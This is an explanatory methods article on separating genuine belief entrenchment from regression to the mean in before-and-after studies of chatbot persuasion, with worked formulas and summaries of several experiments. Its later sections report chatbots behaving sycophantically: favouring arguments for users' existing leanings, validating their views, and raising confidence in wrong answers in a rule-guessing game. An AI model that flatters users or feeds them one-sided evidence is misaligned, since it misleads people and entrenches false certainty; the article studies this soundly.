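# How to tell real belief entrenchment from regression to the mean in studies of AI persuasion

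## How before-and-after studies of AI and belief can mislead

Many studies of AI persuasion use a before-and-after design to test whether talking with a chatbot changes what people believe, and in which direction. A participant rates a claim from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), talks with a chatbot for a few minutes, and rates the claim again. Some of the difference between the two ratings may be regression to the mean rather than an effect of the conversation. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give one nearer the average the next time, even when their beliefs have not changed.

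*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used this design to study conspiracy beliefs. American adults described a conspiracy theory they found credible, a language model restated it as a single sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence on a 0–100 slider. The AI then argued against the theory, and participants rated the sentence again. In the first of two experiments, average confidence among people who had the standard conversation fell from 80.5 to 69.6. The researchers analyzed only people who had started at 50 or above, and the average for a group selected for high first ratings would probably have fallen somewhat on the second rating whatever the chatbot had talked about.

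Other researchers worry that chatbots might entrench beliefs, moving users further toward the side they already held or making them more certain of it. Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, surveyed 249 researchers, of whom 82.3% expected AI advice to drive apart people who leaned opposite ways on a decision. The chatbot in their experiment was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned opposite ways ended up closer together after using it than those who had no chat. Without the no-chat group, that finding would be hard to interpret, because regression to the mean also draws people at opposite extremes toward each other.

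### What a rating contains

The first rating is the starting belief, X, and the second is the final belief, Y. Each rating combines a true belief, T, with measurement error, e. "True" here means stable, not necessarily accurate, so a person can have a true belief of 95 in a false claim. Measurement error is the part of the rating that would differ if the researcher asked again and nothing had happened in between.

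X = T + e

This is the starting point of classical test theory, the traditional account of measurement in psychology. The theory also assumes that true scores and errors are independent of each other, as *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) explains. If the conversation changes nothing, the final belief score is the same true score, T, plus a new error.

Some errors are slips, as when a participant means 84 but lets go of the slider at 90, or misreads a word in the claim. Others come from passing moods. Someone who has just read an infuriating news story may sincerely feel 90% sure for an hour and 80% sure the next day. Rocha and colleagues call this "transient error", which is variation caused by changes in a person's state that are unrelated to what is being measured. If the mood has lifted by the second rating, it produces the same pattern as a slip.

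The interval between ratings matters because a mood that lasts through both produces no drift between them. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), an experiment on moral judgments, seems to show the effect of the interval. Control participants with high initial ratings gave much the same ratings five minutes later, but their ratings had dropped by a follow-up about two weeks afterwards, without any persuasion. The groups were small, so a slight drift over the five minutes could easily have gone unnoticed.

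Reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from true beliefs:

ρ = variance of T ÷ variance of X

Reliability, ρ, runs from 0, where ratings are pure noise, to 1, where they contain no noise. If the errors on two occasions are independent and equally large, and true beliefs don't change, ρ equals the correlation between the two sets of ratings, so researchers can use that correlation to estimate it. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, a survey study that asked people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, found a reliability of roughly 0.67 for single questions about well-being and 0.80 for a scale built from several. Ratings of a claim taken minutes apart will often correlate more strongly, because people remember their answers and their moods persist.

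### Why extreme ratings drift back

In a roughly bell-shaped group whose average is 50, more people have a true belief near 80 than near 100. So among the people who first answered 90, more had an error that pushed their answer up than one that pushed it down. When the researcher asks them again, each answer has a new error, and the new errors average zero, so their average answer tends to fall even if no one's belief has changed.

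The algebra takes two steps. Write μ for the group average. Among people who first answered x, the average true belief is

μ + ρ(x − μ)

which keeps the fraction ρ of their distance from the average and treats the remainder as error. Because the new errors cancel out, this is also their expected final rating. Subtracting x gives the expected change when nothing real has happened:

expected change = −(1 − ρ)(x − μ)

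Because of the minus sign, the change is toward the average, μ, whether the first answer was above or below it. The change is larger when the ratings are noisier or the first answer is farther from μ.

For example, with invented numbers, let the average μ be 50 and the reliability ρ be 0.8. A first rating of 90 is 40 points above average. Four-fifths of 40 is 32, so the expected second rating is 82, a fall of 8 points without any persuasion. People who began at 10 should average 18 on the second rating, and people who began at 50 should still average 50. If the reliability were 0.67, the expected second rating after a 90 would be about 77.

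The group's average stays at 50 and its spread stays the same, so the group as a whole is not becoming more moderate. The spread holds because other people, whose first ratings happened to land too near the middle, move out to the extremes. The same calculation works backwards, so participants who finish at 90 will have started, on average, at 82.

The formula assumes equal spread at both times. Linden (2026), in *Regression to the Mean-Adjusted Sample-Size Determination*, gives a general version, in which the final rating's expected distance from the average is the first rating's distance multiplied by ρσ₂/σ₁. Here ρ is the correlation between the two ratings, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8 and a first standard deviation of 20, the inward drift vanishes if the second standard deviation is 25 and turns outward if it is larger. Extra noise in the second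 rating cannot remove or reverse the inward drift by itself, because it lowers the correlation in the same proportion as it raises the spread, so outward drift requires true beliefs to move apart.

Real ratings also depart from the bell shape, and then the formula is only a guide. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, examined 118 untreated controls from a health-coaching study who had rated their physical health twice, three months apart, on a 0–100 scale. The average among the 34 lowest scorers rose from 36.7 to 44.9, a gain of 8.2 points. The standard formula, which assumes normally distributed scores, gave an expected gain of 3.4 points. A researcher who subtracted the expected gain from the observed one would have wrongly attributed the remaining gain of nearly 5 points to coaching that these people never received.

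### Why the drift belongs to the group

An expected fall of 8 points is an average over many people. If the invented ratings above have a standard deviation of 20, the second ratings of people who began at 90 scatter around 82 with a standard deviation of 12, and about a quarter of these people will give a second rating above 90. A participant who goes from 90 to 82 may have been in a passing mood at the first rating, may have found the chatbot convincing, or both. Two ratings are not enough to tell which explanation is right for one person, so there is no basis for calling that person's change an artifact.

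Two recent essays disagree on how to describe regression to the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* presents it as something that happens whenever two paired measures are imperfectly correlated, so that a student with an extremely high midterm score will on average score less extremely on the final. *Scientific Misunderstanding*, a reply, objects that this wording assigns a direction of change to an individual based on the group someone has placed them in. The objection has force. Suppose a person rates a conspiracy theory at 70, and the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.8. If the person is in a sample of the general public averaging 50, the expected second rating is 66. In a sample of committed believers averaging 85, assuming the same correlation for simplicity, it is 73. The same person is therefore expected to fall in one sample and rise in the other. Both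 figures can be correct, because each is only an average for people in that group who first answered 70. Regression to the mean describes what to expect from noisy ratings and is not itself a cause of change. The causes are whatever produced the noise.

### What the drift does to a study's conclusions

In an uncontrolled study, where everyone talks with the chatbot, drift toward the group's average looks like moderation. The people who started at 90 would drift down 8 points even if the chatbot had no effect. If it entrenches them by 5 points, their final ratings average 87, and they appear to have softened by 3 points. If it talks them down by 5 points instead, their final ratings average 77, and the researcher credits the chatbot with a 13-point reduction. When the group's average is far from the midpoint of the scale, however, people who start between the midpoint and that average will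 drift away from the midpoint and can look mildly entrenched.

For studies that cannot include a comparison group, Linden (2026) recommends testing the observed change against the change expected from regression to the mean instead of against zero. This is an improvement, but the researcher has to know the population average, the spreads and the correlation beforehand, and the test does not rule out other things that might have changed people's answers.

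A control arm, in which participants are randomly assigned to have no AI conversation or one on an unrelated topic, deals with the problem more directly. Because assignment is random, the two arms should have, on average, the same true beliefs and the same errors, and therefore the same drift. Any difference between their final beliefs, beyond what chance would produce, is the effect of the conversation.

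Costello and colleagues added an untreated arm in their second experiment. Its 203 members chatted with the AI about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system, and their confidence in their conspiracy theories fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 among people who had the debunking conversation. Drift therefore accounts for about a tenth of the apparent effect, and the debunking is real. The first experiment had no untreated arm. Random assignment still made comparisons between versions of the chatbot fair, but we can't tell from that experiment alone how much of any one version's drop would have happened anyway. If people in it drifted as much as the later controls did, drift would be a small part of the standard conversation's 10.9-point drop, but more than a third of the 3.8-point drop for the version told to persuade without facts or arguments.

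Control groups also help identify changes that regression to the mean does not explain. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals on a 0–10 scale before and after talking with one of six language models. A quarter of them were assigned to talk about travel instead of policy. After the policy conversations, the standard deviation of opinions had grown by about 0.1, a statistically significant rise that on its own would suggest polarisation. But the difference from the travel group was not significant (p = 0.07), so the experiment leaves open whether the models polarised opinions.

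Researchers usually compare two arms in one of two ways. They can compare the average gain score, which is the final belief minus the starting belief (Y − X), or they can use covariate adjustment, also called ANCOVA, which compares final beliefs while holding the starting belief fixed in a regression. The gain score contains the errors from both measurements, so a person whose first error was high will tend to show a low gain. With random assignment, this does not bias the comparison because it happens equally in both arms. Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2026) note in *Lord's 'paradox' explained* that under randomisation the two methods estimate the same effect, and that covariate adjustment is usually more precise.

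False evidence of entrenchment mostly arises in other ways. One is counting the people whose ratings rose, because noise alone will raise some ratings. *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) found that corrections seemed to backfire most often on the claims that people rated least consistently. Another is using covariate adjustment to compare groups that were not randomly assigned, such as believers and sceptics. People's ratings tend to drift toward their own group's average, so a believer and a sceptic who both start at 60 can be expected to finish with different ratings even if the chatbot changed neither person's belief.

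## Deciding what would count as entrenchment

Entrenchment can show up in a user's position or in their certainty, and researchers can measure it in several ways. The choice of measure matters because the same answers can show entrenchment on one measure and its opposite on another.

### Four measures and one set of answers

Suppose four people rate their support for a policy proposal from 0 to 100, with 50 as the neutral midpoint, then talk with a chatbot and rate the proposal again. Both times, they also rate how certain they are that the side they started on is right. Four people in a control arm start with the same ratings and repeat them exactly, so the example has no noise. All the numbers are invented.

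| Person | Starting belief | Final belief | Movement toward own side | Change in extremity | Change in certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 66 | +6 | +6 | +2 |
| B | 70 | 76 | +6 | +6 | +2 |
| C | 80 | 86 | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| D | 45 | 59 | −14 | +4 | −16 |
| Average | | | +1 | +5.5 | −3 |

The most direct measure is mean movement toward one's own side. Let s be +1 for a person who starts above 50 and −1 for a person who starts below it. Then

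movement = average of s × (Y − X)

where X is the starting belief and Y the final belief. Three people moved 6 points outward and D moved 14 points the other way, so the average is (6 + 6 + 6 − 14) ÷ 4 = +1. The control arm's average is zero, so the chatbot's effect is also +1, a slight entrenchment. People who start at exactly 50 have no side, and a researcher must either leave them out or ask which way they lean.

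Divergence compares the two camps instead of following individuals. In each arm, the researcher takes the average final belief of people who first leaned up and subtracts the average final belief of people who first leaned down. Then

divergence = gap in the AI arm − gap in the control arm

The gap is 76 − 59 = 17 points in the AI arm and 70 − 45 = 25 in the control arm. Divergence is therefore 17 − 25 = −8, so the camps ended up closer together in the AI arm than in the control arm. Divergence differs in sign from mean movement here because it weights the two camps equally, even though one of them contains only D. When the camps are the same size, the chatbot's effect on divergence is twice its effect on mean movement, so the two cannot differ in sign.

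Extremity is the distance of a rating from the midpoint, whichever side it is on:

change in extremity = average of |Y − 50| − average of |X − 50|

By this measure, all four people became more extreme, by 5.5 points on average. That includes D, who went from mild opposition to mild support. Extremity is the distance from the middle in either direction, so someone who switches sides counts as entrenched if they end up further from the middle than they started.

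The last measure needs its own question. If C is a person's rated certainty in the side they started on, then

change in certainty = average of (final C − starting C)

This came to −3, mostly because D became less certain about opposing the proposal. On some questions, certainty and extremity are nearly the same. A participant who rates a factual claim at 95, on a scale from definitely false to definitely true, expresses certainty by choosing a number near the end of the scale. On policy questions the two differ, since a person can be very sure that a moderate amount of gun control is right.

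So four people's answers yield +1, −8, +5.5 and −3, and a researcher who picked a measure after seeing these numbers could report either result. Movement and divergence are the measures of position that best fit the definition of entrenchment, because both depend on which side each person started on. Certainty in that side covers the rest of the definition. Extremity fits worst, though it is a natural choice for a researcher mainly worried about extremism.

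### What noise does to each measure

Without a control arm, mean movement underestimates entrenchment. In the earlier invented group, with an average of 50, a standard deviation of 20 and a reliability of 0.8, people start about 16 points from the midpoint on average. Regression to the mean shrinks that distance by a fifth, so their average movement toward their own side is about −3.2 points even if no one's belief has changed. A chatbot that entrenched people by 3 points would therefore appear to have almost no effect. A control arm shows the same −3.2 points, and subtracting that from the chatbot arm's movement recovers the effect.

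The bias arises because the researcher uses the same noisy rating to determine which side a person is on and to subtract from their final belief. If an error pushes someone's first rating up to 90, the later fall looks like a retreat from their own side. Asking about the side in a separate question would help only as far as its errors were independent of the rating's, and when the two questions are a minute apart, the same passing mood affects both answers.

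Divergence avoids this problem if participants state their leaning before random assignment. Some will click the wrong button or answer in a passing mood, but this will happen about equally often in each arm, so the gap between the camps will shrink by about the same amount in both. The calculation doesn't use starting ratings. Errors in stated leanings can still make the measured effect smaller. Suppose one in ten people in each camp states the wrong leaning, and the chatbot moves everyone toward the side they actually favor. A 10-point widening of the gap would then measure as 8 points. Random assignment also doesn't protect against other differences between the arms, such as how long people wait between stating a leaning and giving a final answer.

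Noise inflates extremity, because a distance has no minus sign to cancel a plus. Take people whose true belief is exactly 50 and whose errors have a standard deviation of 10. Some answer 42 and some 58, and both count as 8 points from the middle. With normally distributed errors, the average measured extremity is

10 × √(2/π) ≈ 8

although the true figure is zero. The inflation fades quickly away from the midpoint. With the same errors, people truly 10 points from the middle measure 11.7 on average, people 20 points away measure 20.2, and for people 30 points away the excess is negligible.

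If the noise is the same before and after the conversation, the inflation cancels out across the whole sample, but not within a subgroup chosen by its first answers. In the invented group above, the second ratings of people who first answered exactly 50 scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 12, so their average extremity rises from 0 to 9.6. A researcher who looked only at these moderates would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had made their views more extreme.

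A conversation could also change how noisy people's answers are. If thinking a question through makes people answer more consistently, and the standard deviation of truly neutral people's errors falls from 10 to 6, their measured extremity drops from 8 to 4.8 points. A control arm does not correct for this, because the controls' answers stay as noisy as before. In the invented group as a whole, halving the standard deviation of the errors would lower average extremity by 1.2 points without changing anyone's true belief, which is enough to matter when the published effects are 2 or 3 points.

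Apart from ceiling effects, errors in certainty ratings average out across a whole sample, but people selected for being very sure at first will tend to seem less sure later. A worse problem is that a rating can measure certainty in a person's current answer or in their original side, and only the latter bears on entrenchment. If a chatbot persuades someone to switch sides and leaves them confident, their certainty in their current answer rises while their certainty in their original side falls sharply.

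### An experiment on thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which a sycophantic chatbot brought people closer together, is the fullest test of divergence so far. They recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each one ten decisions drawn at random from a set of thirty. The decisions included how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, and what tax a hypothetical person owed. The researchers took the thirty tasks from an earlier study by other economists, so they could not choose tasks to suit a result.

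After reading each task, participants clicked one of two buttons to show which way they were leaning, such as "Send little or nothing". The computer then randomly assigned them to no chat, a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Each person met every condition at least three times over the ten tasks. People with no chat went straight to their final decision. The others talked with the chatbot for two and a half to four minutes, starting with a message that stated their leaning. The researchers had drafted this message, but participants could edit it. The more sycophantic chatbot had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

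The researchers had another language model record which arguments the chatbots raised. The baseline chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument favoured the participant's leaning than when it opposed that leaning. The difference was 59 points for the more sycophantic chatbot.

Without a chat, people who had leaned up finished 1.03 standard deviations (SD) above people who had leaned down. After the baseline chat, the first group's choices were 0.11 SD lower and the second group's were 0.10 SD higher, which narrowed the gap by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth. The estimates showed convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only task with even marginal evidence of divergence (p = 0.054) was naming a price for two bags of coffee, and chance alone would produce one or two such results in 30 tests. After the more sycophantic chat, the gap was almost the same as with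 no chat (a difference of −0.03 SD, p = 0.34). Sycophancy therefore pushed people apart compared with the baseline chat, but only enough to cancel the convergence.

In both chat arms, participants became more certain, by 0.12 to 0.20 SD, that the best decision lay close to their final one. That is not entrenchment, because after the baseline chat those decisions had on average moved away from the original leaning. Participants also rated their certainty that the best decision lay on a particular side of a fixed threshold. The baseline chatbot did not make the two camps' ratings diverge, but the more sycophantic one moved them apart by 0.12 SD (p < 0.01). By the two-part definition, the more sycophantic chatbot therefore entrenched people, because it made them surer of their side even though it did not move their choices further toward it.

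Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages to 102 other models, including leading ones available in September 2026. Every model raised more supporting than opposing arguments, but none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic chatbot, so the baseline result is a better guide to ordinary use.

### Could noise or delay explain the convergence?

If a chat only made final choices more erratic, the extra errors would usually average out within each camp and leave the gap between camps unchanged. Errors near the end of a scale don't average out, because there is room for error in only one direction. The problem is worst in the three tasks with two options. Someone who leans toward voting and would have voted can only switch to not voting, so added randomness draws the camps together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those three tasks with ratings of how certain people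 were that a given option was best, the convergence fell from 0.22 to 0.14 SD, which is still statistically significant and is the safer estimate.

For the other 27 tasks, they found no significant relationship between convergence and how close control participants' choices were to the end of the scale they leaned toward (p = 0.148). This is weak evidence against the noise explanation, because 27 tasks give little statistical power and the fitted line slopes the way that explanation predicts. Convergence was about 0.06 SD stronger for every 10 percentage points closer to the end of the scale. The accuracy results are better evidence against noise, because the baseline chat reduced people's errors by 0.12 SD on the seven tasks with a correct answer, whereas added randomness should have increased them.

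The no-chat arm raises a different doubt, because its members gave their final decision almost immediately after stating a leaning, while people in the chat arms waited about three minutes. A leaning is a first impression of an unfamiliar problem. Seconds later, people may still be influenced by that impression, the same mood and a wish to be consistent. These influences may have faded after three minutes of talking about anything. The two camps would then converge more in the chat arms than in the no-chat arm, even if the chatbot's arguments had no effect.

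Conlon and Schwardmann found no relationship between the length of a chat and the amount of convergence. But nearly all the chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes, and participants decided when to stop, so this comparison cannot show how a three-minute chat differs from no chat. The estimate is also imprecise, at zero for each extra minute with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 SD either way. Multiplied by three minutes, that interval is wide enough to include the whole effect.

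Comparing the two chatbots avoids the problem, since chats with each averaged three minutes, so the difference of about 0.18 SD between them must come from what they wrote. The delay still matters for interpreting each chatbot's own effect. If waiting alone drew the camps together by 0.2 SD, the baseline chatbot had almost no effect and the more sycophantic one pushed people apart by nearly 0.2 SD, which would be entrenchment in choices as well as in certainty.

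An effect of delay that large seems unlikely. In the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, control participants also chatted before answering again, and they drifted by only 1.4 points, though a settled conspiracy belief is probably more stable than a hasty leaning. Participants who used AI tools less than weekly converged by only 0.10 SD after the baseline chat, compared with 0.26 SD among weekly users. Waiting should affect both groups alike, so it probably contributes no more than 0.10 SD, unless sycophancy was offsetting it among the infrequent users. A control group that talked with the chatbot about something irrelevant would have resolved this uncertainty.

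### Experiments on political attitudes

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) did use such an arm in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. They ran three experiments with 3,285 participants and measured extremity and certainty instead of divergence. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty about it, had a short discussion with GPT-4o, and rated both again. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate the participant's view and another to question it. A third version had no special instructions, and a fourth talked with participants about owning dogs and cats.

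The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used a newer model, GPT-5, and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used models from three companies. It dropped the chatbot without instructions and split the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots into two versions each, one that gave facts and one that only validated or disagreed.

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that talking with the sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control conversation. The chatbot without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would.

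Random assignment and the comparison with the pet conversation account for ordinary drift, so regression to the mean cannot explain these differences. Extremity is still a somewhat ambiguous measure. If the disagreeable chatbot moved some people across the midpoint, their distance from the midpoint on the new side still counts as extremity, so the 2.28-point drop understates how far people moved from their original side. This matters less for the sycophantic chatbot, which gave people little reason to switch sides. A change in noise could also change extremity, but it would explain an increase only if the sycophantic conversation made people's answers noisier, which fits poorly with their becoming more certain.

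In the third experiment, among the chatbots that gave facts, the sycophantic one left people more extreme than the disagreeable one. There was no such difference among the chatbots that gave no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that a one-sided presentation of facts, not validation, drove the change in attitudes. The comparison does not by itself show how much of the difference came from supporting facts making people more extreme and how much came from opposing facts making them less extreme.

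### How far the two sets of results conflict

The two studies conflict little on chatbots without special instructions, since neither team found that these entrenched people. Rathje and colleagues found no significant rise in extremity, and Conlon and Schwardmann found convergence. A chatbot can be sycophantic in what it writes without making its users more extreme, so Iyer is wrong to infer from the political result that the default model was not behaving sycophantically. Conlon and Schwardmann used GPT-4o for half of their baseline chats, and people in those chats also converged, by 0.18 SD, although the baseline chatbots favoured participants' leanings.

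In the decision experiment, the share of supporting arguments predicted divergence better than ratings of how agreeable or flattering the chatbot was, and flattery was the weakest predictor. This evidence is correlational, but it matches the other team's randomised comparison of chatbots with and without facts.

Chatbots told to be sycophantic made political attitudes more extreme but did not push economic choices apart. Suppose that no one in the political experiments crossed the midpoint. Both camps then moved outward by about 2.68 points, widening the gap between them by about 5.4 points. If attitudes had a standard deviation of 30 points, a figure assumed only for illustration, the divergence would be 0.18 SD. Taken at face value, this conflicts with the decision experiment, where the 95% confidence interval for the more sycophantic chatbot runs from about −0.10 to +0.04 SD.

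Part of the discrepancy may come from the control groups. The political control group talked for a while before answering again, and the decision control group did not. If waiting drew the camps together by 0.1 SD in the decision experiment, that would explain nearly half of the discrepancy. The subject matter probably contributes too. A chatbot can tell someone new to an investment problem useful things, some of which will contradict their first impression. Someone with a settled view on abortion has already heard the main arguments, so a conversation that supplies only agreeable facts is less likely to correct that view and more likely to reinforce it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions that touch on people's identity.

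In both experiments, a strongly sycophantic chatbot made people surer of their views, which were political attitudes in one and a first leaning on an economic decision in the other. The conflict is therefore narrower than the papers' titles and headline findings suggest, and concerns whether strong sycophancy also changes people's positions. Neither experiment can show whether it does so for the kind of question used in the other.

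### How a rational user can become entrenched

Entrenchment can occur without bias, so people who come away more certain have not necessarily ignored evidence or heard only what they liked. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this by analysing a user who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, but wrongly assumes that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world.

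The user has seen some initial data, d₀, and gives each possible hypothesis a probability. The user then states one hypothesis to the chatbot, picked at random in proportion to those probabilities. A sycophantic chatbot replies with a new example, d₁, of the kind that would be typical if the stated hypothesis were true. The user treats the example as independent evidence and updates. Averaged over the hypotheses users might state and the examples they might receive,

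average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

so the average probability of any hypothesis h ends where it began. The reason is that examples arrive exactly as often as the user's own beliefs would predict, and evidence that matches expectations cannot shift beliefs on average. The examples carry no information about which hypothesis is true, because the chatbot chose them by looking at the user and not at the world.

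Individual beliefs can change even when the average does not. Suppose every user gives hypothesis A a probability of 60% and hypothesis B 40%. Examples of a certain type make up four-fifths of what A predicts and one-fifth of what B predicts. Each user states one hypothesis, and the chatbot gives them an example drawn from what that hypothesis predicts. Six users in ten state A, and their average probability for A rises to 74%. The other four state B, and their average probability for A falls to 39%. The overall average is still 60%, but the two groups, which began with identical beliefs, are now 35 points apart only because they happened to state different hypotheses. If the chatbot keeps supplying examples this way, each user approaches certainty in the hypothesis they first stated. A researcher who measured only the average belief would find no effect, while measures of divergence and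 certainty would both show a large one.

The flat average depends on users picking their hypothesis at random. If everyone stated the more likely hypothesis, A, the average would rise to 74% and a sycophantic chatbot would move the whole population in one direction.

United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a related model in which even an ideally rational user can spiral into false confidence because the chatbot validates each bolder version of an idea.

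In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, rational users mostly avoid entrenchment because they know roughly how sycophantic chatbots are and subtract the expected slant from the advice. Suppose two users start with estimates of 70 and 30, and each gives the corrected advice a weight of one quarter. If the slant is what they expect, the gap between them shrinks on average from 40 points to 30. If the chatbot slants its advice toward each user's view by 8 points more than expected, the gap shrinks only to 34. The gap widens only if the unexpected slant exceeds 20 points, half of the original gap. The model fits their finding that frequent AI users converged more, although frequent users may differ from others in many ways besides knowing what to expect.

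The two models differ mainly in whether the user knows that the chatbot's examples are slanted. A user who takes them for a fair sample becomes entrenched by reasoning correctly from a false assumption. If the user allows for the slant, they can learn even from a flattering chatbot, provided that it also gives them some real information.

Batista and Griffiths tested their account in a guessing game with 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, they stated a rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and received another sequence from a chatbot. One chatbot gave sequences that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8, 10, 12 for "increases by 2". Another gave sequences that broke the guess but followed the true rule, such as 2, 8, 14. A third used a fixed list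 of random even numbers, a fourth had no instructions on how to choose sequences, and a fifth was told to be enthusiastic and validating.

With random sequences, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those who received confirming sequences, which fitted their guess, and 5.9% of those who used the default chatbot. Yet average confidence rose by 9.5 points with confirming sequences and 5.4 with the default chatbot, and fell by 56.8 with random sequences. Among participants who never found the rule, confidence in their wrong answer rose by 10.5 points after confirming sequences and fell by 15.8 after disconfirming ones.

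In the random-sequence arm, 16.1% of participants dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, against 1.8% in the confirming arm. This difference cannot explain the result, because even if every missing person in the random arm had gained the full 100 points, the arm's average would still have fallen by more than 30.

The confidence measure has a limitation that matters more for entrenchment. Participants could state a new rule in each round, and the researchers subtracted confidence in the first rule from confidence in the last. Someone who dropped "increases by 2" for another wrong rule and felt more confident in the new one would count as having gained confidence, but would not be entrenched in the original belief. The experiment shows that people became more certain without getting closer to the truth, but not how often they became more certain of the belief they started with.

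Batista and Griffiths could tell warranted confidence from unwarranted because their task had a known rule. On the objective tasks in the decision experiment, people who used the baseline chatbot grew more certain while their errors shrank, so some of their extra certainty was warranted. Political attitudes can't be checked against a correct answer, so a rise in certainty about them doesn't by itself show whether people reasoned badly. Some researchers instead test whether, across people, starting beliefs predict the change in belief. A measure called the Martingale Score is based on this idea.

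## Measuring the starting belief and how noisy it is

To predict how far ratings will drift on their own, researchers need to know how reliable the ratings are. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that experiments on corrections that seem to backfire have rarely reported this. Researchers can estimate reliability by asking the same people the same question twice, or by asking them several similar questions in one sitting.

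### Retesting people who had no conversation

The simplest method is to ask the same question twice in a group that has no relevant conversation and correlate the answers. The interval between the two has to be long enough for the errors to be independent and short enough for true beliefs not to change.

When the retest comes within minutes, some of the error carries over with people's memories and moods. Suppose ratings have a variance of 400, of which 320 comes from true beliefs and 80 from error, so that the reliability is 0.8. If half of the error variance carries over to the second rating, the correlation is

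(320 + 40) ÷ 400 = 0.9

and the researcher concludes that a tenth of the variation is noise when it is really a fifth.

However, people do not remember their answers perfectly. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) asked people for their views on three policy issues twice in the same survey, before and after short messages. About 30% of the second answers differed from the first. In half of those cases, the respondent said their view had stayed about the same.

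If people rate their belief again after several weeks, most will have forgotten their first answer, but some will have changed their minds. Suppose the ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and people's true beliefs now correlate at 0.9 with their earlier ones. The two sets of ratings will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and a researcher who treats 0.72 as the reliability will mistake real change for noise. This happens only when people change by different amounts, because an equal rise in everyone's belief leaves the correlation the same.

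A third rating can separate error from change. Write r₁₂ for the correlation between the first and second ratings, and so on. Then

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ ÷ r₁₃

If the reliability is 0.8 and true beliefs correlate at 0.9 from each occasion to the next, the three correlations are 0.72, 0.72 and 0.648, and the formula correctly gives a reliability of 0.8. It works because error lowers all three correlations by the same factor, while real change accumulates and lowers r₁₃ the most. The ratings must be far enough apart for their errors to be independent, and the reliability must be the same each time.

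The best interval between ratings depends on the purpose. To predict drift in a study whose participants answer again after ten minutes, the relevant figure is the ten-minute correlation, including the effects of memory and mood, since these will also affect the study's participants. In the invented group with an average of 50, a correlation of 0.9 implies that people who start at 90 will fall by 4 points. The three-week correlation of 0.72 implies a fall of 11 points, far too much for a ten-minute study. To learn how well a single rating measures someone's stable belief, the researcher needs the longer interval and a way to allow for real change.

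Small retest groups give imprecise estimates of the retest correlation. A correlation of 0.8 among 50 people has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.67 to 0.88, so the expected fall from a starting score of 90 could be from 5 to 13 points. With 200 people, the interval narrows to between 0.74 and 0.84.

A reliability figure also belongs to the group that produced it. With a standard deviation of 20 and a reliability of 0.8, the errors have a standard deviation of

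20 × √(1 − 0.8) ≈ 9 points

Suppose a study recruits only committed believers, whose ratings have a standard deviation of 12. If their errors are just as large, their reliability is only 0.44, because their true beliefs vary less while the noise stays the same. The size of the error in points is therefore more comparable across studies than the reliability. To estimate it from a retest, the researcher divides the standard deviation of the changes by √2.

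### Asking more than one question

Parallel items are differently worded questions about the same belief. A researcher might ask people how likely it is that NASA staged the moon landings, then how likely it is that astronauts walked on the moon, and reverse the second score. If both questions measure the same true belief with equally large, independent errors, the correlation between the two scores equals the reliability of each question. People answer both questions in one sitting, so their true beliefs have no time to change. But the questions may not mean quite the same thing to everyone, which lowers the correlation, and a passing mood may affect both answers, which raises it.

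Averaging the items gives a better measure than any one of them. The true belief is the same in every item, while the variance of the averaged error is that of a single error divided by the number of items, k. This leads to the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

reliability of the average = kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average of three items that each have a reliability of 0.8 has a reliability of 2.4 ÷ 2.6, or about 0.92. Someone whose average answer is 90, in a group averaging 50, should then drift down by about 3 points, instead of the 8 expected with a single item.

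The formula overestimates reliability when items share errors. Suppose half of the error variance in the example comes from a mood that affects every answer in the sitting. Averaging three items shrinks only the other half, so the reliability rises only to 0.86, and adding more items can't raise it past 0.89. The shared mood also makes the items correlate at 0.9, and a researcher who entered that figure in the formula would get a reliability of 0.96. Shared errors may partly explain why a scale built from several questions had a reliability of only 0.80 in the well-being survey that retested people after four weeks. The formula predicts the same reliability from just two questions with a reliability of 0.67 each.

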